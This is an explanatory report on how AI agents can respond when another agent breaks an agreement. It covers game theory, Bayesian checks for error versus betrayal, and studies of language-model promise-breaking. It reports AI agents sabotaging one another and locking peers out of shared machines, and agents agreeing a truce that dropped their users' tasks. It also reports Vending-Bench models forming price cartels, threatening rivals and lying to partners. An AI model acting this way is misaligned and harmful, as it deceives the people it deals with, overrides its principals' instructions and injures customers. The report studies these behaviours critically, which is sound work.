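# How an AI agent should respond when another agent breaks an agreement

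## Agreements between AI agents and the game theory of breaking them

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a language model, that takes actions towards a goal on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents make agreements with agents that serve other principals when they buy services, exchange information or hand work to one another. A breach is any departure from what the two sides agreed, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, an agent may fail to deliver on the promised day, or deliver something worthless, because of a fault, a misunderstanding or a chance to gain. A betrayal is a breach that an agent commits deliberately for its own advantage.

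How an AI agent should respond to a broken agreement is partly a legal question and partly an engineering one, but the most precise work on it comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists have known since the 1950s that people who expect to meet again can have good reason to keep promises that no court will enforce. Their results also apply to software, with some complications.

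### What an agreement between agents is

The loosest form of agreement is a promise in a message, where one agent writes that it will do something and the other plans around it. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk because they take nothing to make and bind nobody. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine language models departed from a publicly announced action in about 57% of one-shot scenarios, though the experimenters had assigned the announcements.

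A promise can also be part of a contract between the agents' principals. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, produced the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation. Where a state enacts it, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because no human reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome surprises that person. Under an optional article, one party may not rely on an automated action that the other party could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known that the other could not have expected it.

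In a machine-enforced agreement, software prevents breaches. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes one such design. The parties write their terms in a formal language, and the agent that does the work runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. Before each action on the outside world, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the terms. A small program checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid.

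In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, requires hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and puts 300 euros in escrow, which the Airlock holds until the work is done. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission but has no qualifying rating, and the booking fails. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the agency receives the escrow without further approval from the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets its money back.

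Such a system leaves far fewer breaches to respond to, but it covers only what the parties managed to write down. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that stating the parties' intentions formally takes substantial work, and that enforcement cannot fix an agreement whose terms are wrong. A program can easily confirm that a file of traffic data arrived by six in the morning, but it is harder to establish whether the speeds in the file are from this morning or last week. Promises and ordinary contracts will therefore remain common, and agents will still have to decide what to do when one is broken.

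The loss from a breach usually lands on the injured agent's principal. If promised data fails to arrive, a firm's vans sit in traffic and its customers complain. The agent typically has no money of its own to lose, and the law does not generally treat it as a person who can owe or collect damages, although the people or companies behind it may be liable. Agency law, the body of rules on acting for others, has always dealt with three parties: the principal, the agent and the third party they deal with. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that third parties would stop dealing with agents at all if principals could keep the gains from their agents' deals and refuse liability for the harm. This matters to designers because when an agent retaliates or walks away from a partner, its principal bears the loss, and the harm to the other side also falls on a person or a firm.

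### Two delivery firms and one morning

Suppose two delivery firms, A and B, work in the same city. Each firm's vans record traffic speeds, and each firm's agent has promised to send the other its fresh data every morning. The data saves the receiver time and fuel, but sending it takes some effort and helps a competitor. The table shows the payoffs for one morning under each combination of choices, with A's payoff first.

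| | B sends | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A sends | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call sending cooperation and withholding defection. If B sends, A gets 3 by sending and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 by sending and 1 by withholding. A gets more by withholding in both cases, and because the table is symmetrical, so does B. But if both withhold, each gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both sent. A game is called a prisoner's dilemma when each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. The name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom gains by confessing.

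An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The game played on a single morning has exactly one equilibrium, in which both agents withhold. Their promise the night before to do otherwise does not change this, because it did not change any payoff in the table. If the agents play only once, and nobody outside the game will reward honesty or punish dishonesty, an agent that cares only about its own firm's payoff has no reason to keep its word.

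### Why a possible tomorrow changes the answer

The firms expect to exchange data for months, so they are in a repeated game, the same game played many times by players who can react to earlier rounds. A's agent has to weigh this morning's gain against what B will do afterwards. To do this, it needs a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the arrangement will end. If a firm cares equally about every morning, but there is a 10% chance each day that the exchange stops for outside reasons, δ is 0.9.

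Suppose B's agent sends its data every morning until A fails to send, and withholds for good after that. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If A keeps its promise, it gets 3 today, 3δ for tomorrow, 3δ² for the day after and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If A withholds today, it gets 5 now and then 1 every morning, because B stops sending and A's best reply is to keep withholding too. That stream is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

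3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. With δ at 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and the breach 14. With δ at 0.3, honesty is worth about 4.3 and the breach about 5.4, so a firm that expects the arrangement to collapse soon will take the 5 and go.

B's threat must also be believable. If B would earn less by punishing A than by letting the matter drop, A could reasonably expect B to let it drop. The threat in this example is believable because once each agent expects the other to withhold, sending would earn 0 and withholding earns 1, so each has an interest in carrying out the punishment. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) uses this kind of threat in a general proof, in which players sustain a good outcome by switching to the single-round equilibrium after any deviation.

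Tit-for-tat is a gentler rule in which each side cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. If B withholds its data on Tuesday, A withholds on Wednesday, then resumes on Thursday if B sent its data on Wednesday. The penalty is smaller than under grim trigger, so firms must care more about the future for it to deter them.

All of this depends on the end being uncertain. If both agents know that Friday's exchange is the last, they treat it as a single round and both withhold. Thursday's conduct then cannot affect Friday's, so both withhold on Thursday too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day back to Monday. When the last round is fixed and known, constant defection is the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Yet Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that real players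 often cooperate in long games with a known end. One explanation they discuss is that if there is even a small chance that the other player will reward good conduct when self-interest alone would not lead it to, behaving well for most of the game can be the better strategy. Still, a designer who can choose would do better to leave the agreement's end date open.

### The folk theorem

The prospect of future dealings can support cooperation, but it can also support many other patterns of conduct, so the right response to a broken agreement can't be deduced from first principles. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, almost any pattern of conduct can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided it gives each player more on average than the minimum the others could hold that player to. In the traffic example that minimum is 1, because either firm can secure at least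 that much by always withholding.

Friedman proved a version for outcomes that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the single round. Fudenberg and Maskin extended it to any outcome above the floor, and required that the players' threats be credible at every stage. Their result always holds for two players, but with three or more it needs a technical condition that lets the group reward those who carried out a punishment.

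The range is wide. The firms might both send every morning, for an average of 3 each. They might take turns, A sending on even days and B on odd days, for an average of about 2.5 each. Or A might send every day while B sends only every other day, which gives A an average of about 1.5 and B about 4. Even this last arrangement, which looks like exploitation, is an equilibrium if any deviation ends the exchange for good and δ is at least about 0.84. A accepts it because 1.5 is better than the 1 it would get each day after the exchange ended. Mutual withholding from the first day is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are.

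The punishments vary as much as the patterns do. Firms can sustain daily exchange by threatening to withdraw permanently after one breach or, if they are patient enough, to withdraw just long enough to cancel the breaker's gain. Game theory can rule out some responses, such as threats that nobody would carry out, but it does not select one from those that remain. A designer has to choose on other grounds, such as how often messages go astray, how much loss the principal can tolerate, and which strategies the other agents are likely to use.

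The political scientist Robert Axelrod took up the last of these in the 1980s. He invited people to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and played every program against every other. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It also won the second, which had 63 entries and in which the players did not know how long each match would last. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it was never the first to defect, it retaliated, it forgave, it did not try to outscore its opponent, and it was simple.

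Tit-for-tat's two victories are weaker evidence for using it generally than many readers assumed. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code of all 63 entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative of it, by Otto Borufsen, won 31%. The field suited tit-for-tat unusually well because the entrants knew the results of the first tournament, many had written programs to get along with it, and the average program cooperated about three quarters of the time. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. In a field of 272 strategies, the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th, behind later researchers' programs, most of them trained by machine. Tit-for-tat is a sound starting point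 among cooperative partners who rarely make mistakes, but an agent on an open network cannot count on such partners.

### Five responses to a breach

The injured agent has five responses open to it, which it can combine or use in turn.

- Retaliation, such as withholding tomorrow's data, needs a relationship that will last long enough for the breaker to feel the loss, and a breaker that can tell what the loss is for.
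- Forgiveness, a return to cooperation after the breach, needs some ground for expecting the other side to cooperate as well, which may be scarce, since trust is hard to restore after a betrayal among people and language models alike, as Chaipat, Das and Dube note in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026).
- Exit, which means ending the relationship and dealing with someone else or with no one, needs a tolerable alternative, and it deters only a partner that has something to lose by the parting.
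- Public complaint works through reputation, what third parties believe about an agent from its past conduct, and so it needs an audience that believes the complaint and a breaker that cannot cheaply start afresh under a new identity, a condition that Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli analyse in *Tempting the Agent* (2026).
- Reporting the breach to the principal, to the platform on which the agents met or to the legal authorities needs a recipient with the power to act, and evidence good enough to act on.

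Unlike a person, an AI agent can reappear as several copies or under another name, and its operator can reset it or run it with no memory of earlier dealings. A sanction, meaning a cost imposed on an agent for breaking an agreement or rule, may then fall on an agent that had no part in the breach. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that sanctioning the wrong AI does not deter the one responsible.

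## Checking whether the agreement was broken on purpose

Suppose A's agent looks for B's traffic data at six on Tuesday morning and finds none. B may have withheld the data to gain an advantage over a competitor. Or B's server may have crashed, a dispatcher at A may have told B not to send the data this week, or B's agent may have thought the deal excluded public holidays. If A withholds its own data in return, it might deter B in the first case. In the others, it punishes a firm that did nothing dishonest, and B's agent may well think A has broken the agreement.

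A's agent can first check what B promised, then what it has observed itself, and then whether anyone changed the promise or released B from it. If the promise still stood, the agent considers whether an error or a conflicting instruction explains the missing data, and finally asks B's agent. The early checks take little effort because they mostly need A's own records.

### What B promised

The agent should reread the original messages, because it may have summarized "every morning" as "by six". Rereading won't help if both sides agree on the wording but disagree about what it requires. Suppose firms A and B agreed to share "a fair amount" of data, and A has forty vans while B has ten. A's agent may think both firms should send the same number of records, while B's agent may think each firm should send whatever its vans collect. A's agent would then see B falling short every day, even though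 B is doing everything its own agent thinks they agreed to.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents in this position. In its simplest example, two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Bach gives the larger total, while Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player. If they let a coin toss that both can see decide, they get 3 and 1.5 on average, which gives the highest product of the two payoffs. A reasonable designer could design an agent to follow any of these three standards, and two agents that follow different standards may end up at different concerts.

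The mistake becomes more harmful when an agent also punishes. Stastny and colleagues trained agents on a grid game with two kinds of coin. One kind rewards the players only if both step on it together, and it rewards one player more than the other. The second kind rewards only the player whose colour it carries. The players get the largest total reward by always taking the joint coins, but their rewards are more equal if the less favoured player sometimes takes a coin of its own. The agents used a learned form of tit-for-tat that cooperates until it detects a defection and then punishes. Agents that aimed for the largest total classified some of the other player's moves as defection and punished them, although the other player was following an impartial idea of fairness.

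The researchers scored each pairing from 0, for complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best result possible under at least one of the two principles. Two agents that both aimed for the largest total scored 0.82. When the first player aimed for the largest total and the second for equality, the score was 0.12. When the first aimed for equality and the second for the largest total, it was 0.92, probably because the less favoured player then did not want extra coins and so did nothing the other would punish.

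Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable principles and added a step before punishment, in which the agent checked whether the other side's conduct fit a different principle on the list. If it did, the agent drew a principle from the list again instead of punishing. When the first player in the failed pairing had this extra step, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.91. When only the second player had it, the score rose to 0.69.

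A flexible agent that accepts either principle always ends up with equality when its partner accepts only equality, so a partner can gain by being stubborn. Requiring principles to be impartial offers some protection. Suppose one possible deal gives A 15 and B 10, and another gives A 1 and B 11. No principle that ignores which player is which would support the second deal, since it has a lower total, a poorer worst-off player and more inequality. If B's agent insists on it, A's agent has grounds to suspect a pretext. To apply this test, an agent must know roughly what the deal is worth to the other side. The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs exactly, but commercial agents rarely will.

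### What A's agent observed

B may have sent the data even if A's folder is empty, so A's agent should check its own delivery logs and filters. If the complaint is that B's data was stale, the agent can compare the speeds in that data with those A's vans recorded on the same streets.

Some models do this kind of cross-checking much better than others. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes a test in which an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources. One source lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest reports. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while the more capable Mythos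 5 stayed near 85%. A designer who uses a weaker model would do well to make comparing reports a step in the agent's procedure.

### Whether someone had released the promise

A cancelled promise is no longer binding, so the agent has to know who may cancel it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this power standing. The person the promise was made to has standing, and so does anyone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy. Seniority alone does not give someone standing. If a manager tells an assistant to drop a promise it made to Alice, the promise still binds the assistant unless Alice or the policy gave the manager that power.

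Wei and colleagues tested six language models in a simulated workplace chat. A team member asked the assistant to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room when the agenda was final, and the assistant promised to do it. Later someone cancelled the request. Depending on the episode, this was the person who had made it, a colleague whom that person had named, another colleague, the manager or a bot. The researchers designed 1,440 episodes and reported results on 1,080. The table gives the results when the assistant had no written policy on who may cancel.

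| Model | Dropped the promise though nobody had cancelled | Dropped it without asking after someone without standing cancelled | Carried it out after a valid cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 67% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 32% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 58% | 21% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 4% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 28% | 0% |

The smallest models tended to acknowledge a cancellation and then act on the old promise a few turns later. The larger ones kept track of the conversation but deferred to whoever spoke. When an ordinary colleague told them outright to drop the promise, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. When the person who was owed the promise had cancelled it and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67% of runs.

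Four of the six models also rarely checked second-hand reports. When a colleague said that Alice no longer wanted the room, the right response was to ask Alice, but these models did so in at most 10% of runs.

If B's agent behaves like these models, a stray remark from one of B's own staff could lead it to stop sending the traffic data. A would see a missing file with no explanation. B would be in breach, since nobody at B can release it from a promise made to A, but it would not have betrayed A. A's agent should also search its own side's messages, because a dispatcher at A may have told B to stop. Whether that counts as a release depends on whether A gave the dispatcher the authority to grant one.

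A paragraph of policy stating who may cancel worked best when combined with a ledger in which the assistant recorded each promise, the person owed, its current status and who had changed it. With the ledger alone, most models almost never carried out cancelled promises, but models also recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. With both, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, against 49% with the policy alone. Qwen3.5-9B handled only 48% correctly with both. The chats were scripted and a single team shared the assistant, so the rates may differ between firms. A ledger like this would still give A's agent a definite record to check.

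### Error or cheating: a worked example

If the promise was clear, the data really is missing and nobody cancelled, B appears to have broken the agreement. The probability that B is cheating depends on what share of partners cheat and how often honest partners appear to cheat.

Suppose that 5% of partners are cheats who withhold every time, and that honest partners appear to breach 10% of the time because of errors. Out of 1,000 partners, 50 are cheats, and all 50 fail to deliver a file on a given morning. Of the 950 honest partners, 95 also appear to fail. Cheats therefore account for 50 of the 145 apparent failures, or about 34%. An agent that retaliated after every missing file would punish an honest partner about two times in three.

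The 50 cheats fail again on a second morning. If honest partners' errors are independent, about 9.5 of the 95 who failed the first time also fail again. Cheats now make up 50 of the 59.5 partners who failed both times, or about 84%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of cheating after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence from a cheat ÷ chance of it from an honest partner).

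The odds start at 1 to 19. Each apparent breach multiplies them by 10 (1 ÷ 0.1), so they become 10 to 19 after the first and 100 to 19 after the second.

The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions. In the table below, each row after the first changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

| Assumption | Cheating likely after one apparent breach | After two |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 34% | 84% |
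| 20% of partners are cheats | 71% | 96% |
| Honest partners appear to breach 30% of the time | 15% | 37% |
| Cheats withhold only half the time | 21% | 57% |
| An error has an 80% chance of recurring the next morning | 34% | 40% |

The jump from 34% to 84% in the last row assumes that the two failures are independent, but software faults often share a cause. If an expired password stopped B's data on Tuesday, it will probably stop it on Wednesday too, so A's agent learns very little from the second missing file. A failure a month later, after a run of good deliveries, would be better evidence of a second cause.

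The same caution applies when several partners fail at once. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model gave their branches of a software project the same name. In another, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. If three of A's partners run on the same model and all fail on Tuesday, the failures may have a single cause.

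The 10% error rate may also be too low for current software. In 8% to 64% of runs in the workplace study, models dropped promises that nobody had cancelled, though some of these failures came from one task whose instructions left out the text to be posted. With an error rate of 31%, as for Qwen3.8-27B, cheating would be only about 15% likely after a single apparent breach.

If the agent assumes that cheats withhold every time, one kept promise clears a partner completely. But if a cheat withholds half the time, a delivery on the promised morning cuts the odds that the partner is a cheat by only a little under half. A careful cheat could withhold about as often as honest partners fail. Counting failures would never expose it, so the agent would have to check whether the failures tend to come when B has most to gain.

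### How often language models break promises for gain

The figure of 5% was only an illustration. The April 2026 study of cheap talk by Shi and colleagues is some of the most direct evidence on how readily language models break their word. The researchers used six standard games in groups of three to five players. They told a model which actions it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. They put each situation to each of nine models five times and took the most common answer. On average, the models broke 57% of their announcements, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

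That overall rate mixes harmless changes of plan with exploitation, so the researchers sorted the broken promises by who gained. Models broke their promises 73% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when they could gain only by hurting it. The second case is closer to what this report calls betrayal, and its rate varied widely between models.

In one of the games, each player has five tokens and may put any number into a pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and divide equally among the players. A player earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the larger Qwen3 model broke their announcements in 83% of situations. A model that always contributed nothing would break its announcements equally often, because the announced contribution was zero in one situation out of six. Their announcements seem to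 have had no effect on what these models contributed. Qwen3-30B never broke its announcement in this game.

The models also showed no sign of noticing most of the promises they broke. The researchers had another language model rate the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and for most of the nine models, the majority scored low for awareness. In these cases, the model either didn't mention its announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging that it was departing from it. Written reasoning may omit something that affected the choice, but this evidence suggests that the usual failure is closer to ignoring a promise than to planning to break it.

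This makes error and betrayal harder to tell apart. An agent that picks the best payoff without considering its promise has not decided to betray anyone, but it will do the same thing whenever the payoffs are the same. When predicting what it will do, A's agent should therefore treat it like an agent that cheats on purpose.

However, the study can't supply a starting probability for B, because the models had not chosen the announcements, the instructions told them to maximise their payout, and there was no second round in which anyone could respond. If A's agent took 38% as the share of cheats among its partners, it would put the chance of cheating at about 86% after a single missing file, and it would start many quarrels with honest firms. A's own record of past failures and what caused them would be a better source.

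### Conflicting instructions and the turf war

An agent may also do harm because its principal gave it a task that conflicts with someone else's. Anthropic published an experiment on this in August 2026. In each episode, three instances of the same Claude model worked from separate virtual machines on server software that ran on a fourth. Each had instructions to rewrite the software in a different programming language, but only one version could end up in use. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and watched each episode for four hours.

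All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, in some cases by shutting the others out of the shared machine or disguising what they were doing. Each agent correctly saw that others were interfering with its work but mistook the reason, since the others were following instructions just like its own.

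If another agent keeps overwriting an agent's work, that alone does not show sabotage, because a colleague with an incompatible assignment would do the same. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely under both explanations does not change the odds between them, so even a hundred overwritten files would not help the agent decide. It would have to look for something that only one of the explanations predicts.

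The researchers sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force by locking the others out, all but one agent gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was still going when time ran out. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, which Anthropic attributes to the models' repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

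Mythos 5 had a high truce rate, but in some episodes with it and with the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout and making peace. Anthropic concludes that a model that is better at carrying out tasks is not necessarily better at coordinating, and may take forceful action sooner.

Many truces began when an agent recognised that the others had conflicting orders. The agents apologised in notes attached to their work, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One instance of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity."

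In several other truces, Mythos 5 instances agreed to test the three versions against each other and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust proposed measures that looked neutral but that it expected to favour Rust. The other two accepted the result and abandoned the work their users had asked for. The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that two of the three users had their tasks dropped under an agreement that only the agents had made. An agent that discovers conflicting instructions should raise the conflict with the people who gave them, since those people can withdraw the instructions.

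According to the same commentary, the researchers built the conflict into the experiment, gave the agents administrator rights and tested only Claude models. Anthropic says that behaviour in real deployments inspired the experiment but describes no particular case. The results therefore don't show how often such conflicts happen. The experiment also involved no agreement. But it is evidence about how agents explain interference, and an agent that hasn't received a promised delivery has to make the same kind of judgement.

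### Asking the other agent

If A's own records fit more than one explanation, A can ask B's agent a question to help tell them apart. The answer is more useful the more differently a cheat and an honest partner would reply. If both would say "our server was down", that reply doesn't help A tell whether B cheated.

Evidence that a cheat would struggle to produce is more informative. Suppose A's agent asks for the server's error log after one apparent breach, and honest partners can supply a convincing log 80% of the time but cheats only 10%. If a convincing log arrives, the probability of cheating falls from 34% to about 6%. If it doesn't, the probability rises to about 70%. These rates are invented too, but with them A's agent learns nearly as much from the answer to one good question as from a second missing file, and it can ask on the first morning.

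Questions about facts are likely to work better than questions about motive. If a model broke its promise without taking the promise into account, it had no motive for breaking it and may make up a plausible one when asked. A's agent can ask what instruction B's agent was following, who gave it, whether anyone had cancelled the exchange, and when the next file will arrive. A can check most of the answers later. B's agent may also apologize, but whether to believe the apology is a separate question, which is part of deciding whether to forgive.

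While it waits, A's agent can limit the damage by routing its vans using last week's speeds, without harming B or accusing anyone. It should also set a deadline for the reply, because otherwise a cheating agent could keep collecting A's data for as long as the conversation lasted.

Sometimes a manager at B will have ordered the data stopped to hurt a competitor. In that case the breach was deliberate, even though B's agent only followed orders, and A will have to take the matter up with the firm.

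## Deciding whether the agreement deserves to be enforced

Once A's agent has established that B broke the agreement on purpose, it should ask, before responding, whether the agreement is worth defending. The folk theorem includes only the players' payoffs, so a threat of punishment will stabilise an agreement just as well if it hurts someone outside the game.

### How punishment holds a cartel together

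A cartel is a group of competitors that agree not to compete, usually by fixing prices. Suppose three sellers each run a vending machine on the same street, and each drink costs them $1.00. Every day 90 people buy a drink from the cheapest machine, or split evenly among the three if the prices match. The sellers agree to charge $2.15, so each sells 30 drinks and earns $34.50 a day.

If one seller drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 drinks and earns $102.60, $68.10 more than before. The others then cut their prices too, until the price falls to $1.10 and each seller earns $3 a day. Each day of this price war costs the undercutter $31.50 compared with keeping the agreement, so a three-day war more than cancels its gain. A seller that expects such a war will leave its price at $2.15.

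The sellers face the same problem as in the traffic-data case, and the threat of a price war solves it. But customers pay $94.50 a day more at $2.15 than at $1.10, all of which goes to the sellers. The undercutter saved customers money by breaking its word, and sellers that punish it are trying to get the price back up. A machine-enforced price floor would be even worse for customers, because the software would block the first undercut.

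Language models make such threats without anyone telling them to. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, described one case in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* in May 2026. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on prices with its competitors and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, but reasoned that no rule forbade coordinating prices. It often threatened a price war against agents that left the agreed price. It asked one competitor to restore its prices, warning that the competitor "would bleed out first".

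### The Vending-Bench Arena games

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500, a simulated vending machine in San Francisco and a year to make money. Under its instructions, only its final bank balance counts. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately.

In July 2026 Andon Labs reported on games between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models wrote to each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

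Andon Labs (2026) later noted in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. At first it refused, pointing out that price-fixing breaks the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later it suggested holding prices level anyway. Antipov's *Заработал больше всех — и тут же начал угрожать конкурентам* (2026) reports that when Sol declined and wrote that Opus 5 should be removed from the test for illegal conduct, Opus 5 turned to threats and offers of reward. Miranda's *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also acted as a wholesaler and offered competitors bulk discounts if they kept to its retail prices.

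Opus 5 built these agreements and then broke them. Across the games, it broke 11 truces, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. In one game, it promised Kimi K3 that their pact would last all year, silently broke the pact 12 days later, and waited another week to admit it. In another, it emailed a proposal to end the price war while planning to keep cutting prices on its most profitable products.

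Sol repeatedly reported Opus 5's proposals to the simulation's management. Every report got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. An agent that objected to the cartel could refuse to join and set its own prices, but it had no authority to appeal to.

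The 11 broken truces did less damage than the proposals and threats that set up the cartels, which a count of broken promises leaves out. Each truce was an agreement to stop undercutting, and Opus 5 broke it by lowering its prices, which helped customers. Opus 5's lies to Kimi K3 are a good reason to distrust it in an honest deal, but they don't justify enforcing the truce.

Opus 5's reported balance of $11,182 is not evidence that breaking truces is profitable, although the news coverage also suggests that the betrayals were. TechRepublic and Vending Times both give the figure as Opus 5's average balance in the competitive games, but on Andon Labs' leaderboard it is the model's score in the single-agent test, where there are no rival agents to betray. By TechRepublic's own account, Sol won in the Arena, even though it paid customers $655 in refunds and Opus 5 paid $8.54 over six games.

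How readily models collude varies a lot from one release to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in an earlier set of Arena games, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, though it still lied to suppliers. Its two opponents, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude either. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will treat cartels the same way after its underlying model changes.

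### High prices without an agreement

Agents can also reach cartel prices without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. Each program tried different prices, tracked the resulting profits and gradually favoured the prices that had earned most. The programs could see recent prices but could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competitors.

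To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both returned to roughly the old price. The programs had learned to punish a price cut and then to stop punishing. Adding sellers weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The share of the extra profit fell from about 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

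These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than they would get in most markets. Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave agents running on GPT-4 a similar pricing task and told them to seek long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than competitive sellers would, although their instructions didn't mention collusion. When the researchers added a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The agents that charged more also wrote more in their plans about avoiding price wars.

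This is a problem for anyone who wants to give an agent a general rule of retaliation. Tit-for-tat is a reasonable way to protect an exchange of traffic data, but a pricing agent that follows it will match every price cut and every increase, and a competitor that notices will learn not to cut. The result can be price fixing that the designer never intended.

### Competition law in 2026

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. American courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself, so a prosecutor does not have to show that customers paid more, and an individual can go to prison for up to ten years. Courts treat competitors that divide a market between them the same way. Miranda describes how Opus 5 at one point proposed splitting the market by product line and reasoned that this would not be an anticompetitive agreement. A firm whose agent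 acted on that reasoning could have been as liable as if it had fixed prices.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids both practices and makes such agreements void. A cartel member therefore can't ask a court to enforce the agreement against a member that undercuts the others.

Price fixing is illegal even when software carries it out. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers, partly with code he had written to carry out the agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's direction, and hold the firm liable for the algorithm's prices. Courts have less often considered agreements that two agents reached by email without any person's knowledge, but a firm would be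 unwise to count on escaping liability for one.

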